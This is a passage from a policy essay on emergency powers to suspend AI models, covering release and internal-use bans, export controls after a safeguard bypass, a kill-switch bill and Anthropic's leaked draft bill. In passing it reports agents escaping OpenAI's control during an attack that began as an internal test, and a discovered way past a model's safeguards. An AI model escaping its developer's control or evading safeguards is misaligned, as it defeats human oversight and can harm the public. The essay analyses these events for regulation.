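A ban on release keeps a dangerous model from the public, but the company can still run it internally. Such a ban would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from an internal test. The MONITOR Act has this gap because it requires approval only at release. The draft SAFE AI Act would close the gap by covering internal use.

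A ban on internal use would have stopped the attack, but a blanket ban could do harm by shutting down the AI that developers use to monitor other AI systems. A regulator would do better to ban particular activities, such as hacking tests or agents that work without supervision.

Withdrawing a model that people already use is hardest, yet the US government has done something close to it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the government had learned of a way, discovered by Amazon researchers, to get past Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls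 later that month.

This shows that the government was willing to act against a major developer, at least briefly. It is weaker evidence that a long suspension would be credible, since the controls ended within weeks. It also shows that an order can have effects well beyond what its wording covers. A regulator could limit the damage in advance by requiring developers to be able to withdraw a model from some users and uses while keeping it available for others, and by requiring essential services to keep a second supplier.

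### The July shutdown bill

The bill that followed the Hugging Face attack would create an explicit emergency power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. According to Roll Call, it would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch" and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. The government's cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

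A company without a working switch could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an order up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year. That is a large sum even for a frontier developer, and far more than California's $1 million.

The power would be useful only if the department knew about the emergency in time. In July it would not have known which company to give an order to, or what to order, until a week after the attack had ended. An emergency power therefore depends on fast reporting and monitoring at least as much as on the size of the fine.

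The bill also provides only for shutting a model down, the equivalent of the last column in the NRC's table. Someone else would have to supply the milder responses.

### A hearing before the order or after it

Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would make a suspension much harder to obtain. Under the conditions described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

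Under that test, the government would probably have lost a case over the July attack. Agents had escaped OpenAI's control, but they caused far less than $1 billion in damage, and the attack was over before anyone could have gone to court. The draft would also rule out the Homeland Security orders that Lieu and Moran propose.

Critics objected to the draft's rules for evaluators as well as to the court hearing. Evaluators could register without meeting any standard and take payment from the laboratory they evaluate, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price, as Gujarat's auditors seem to have done. Anthropic promised to rewrite a different part of the draft, the wording on overriding state laws, which it described as "not precise enough".

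Anthropic had two models blocked in June, so it had an obvious interest in having a judge review the government's decisions, but it also had a point. An official who can suspend a company without a hearing can do it over a misunderstood test, a run of bad luck or a political grudge like Yang Guozhong's. A hearing makes the official state the reason and lets the developer answer it. A developer that trusts this procedure has less to fear from reporting an incident.

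Hearings also take time, and the company holds most of the evidence, so the burden of proof is very important. The NRC may close a reactor because it lacks reasonable assurance of safety, so missing evidence counts against the operator. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent, so a developer that kept poor logs would be harder to suspend than one that kept good ones.

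Even a favourable rule may not be enough if officials are timid, as the NRC's delay over Davis-Besse showed.

A regulator can act quickly and still give the developer a hearing if it acts first and holds the hearing afterwards. Under the NRC's rules, a finding that an operator has appealed still counts until the staff change it in writing. American law lets an agency suspend a licence without the usual warning when public safety requires it, and a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order very quickly, normally for up to 14 days if the other side has had no notice. An AI regulator could have a similar power to pause a specified activity for two weeks, but it would need a judge's approval to extend the pause and a full hearing before it could revoke the licence. If the regulator was wrong, the developer would lose two weeks, about as long as OpenAI chose to pause some of its training.

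The developer might wait out the two weeks, so the order would also have to require it to hand over its logs and let inspectors in. If it refused, the judge could extend the pause for that reason alone, without deciding whether the model was dangerous.
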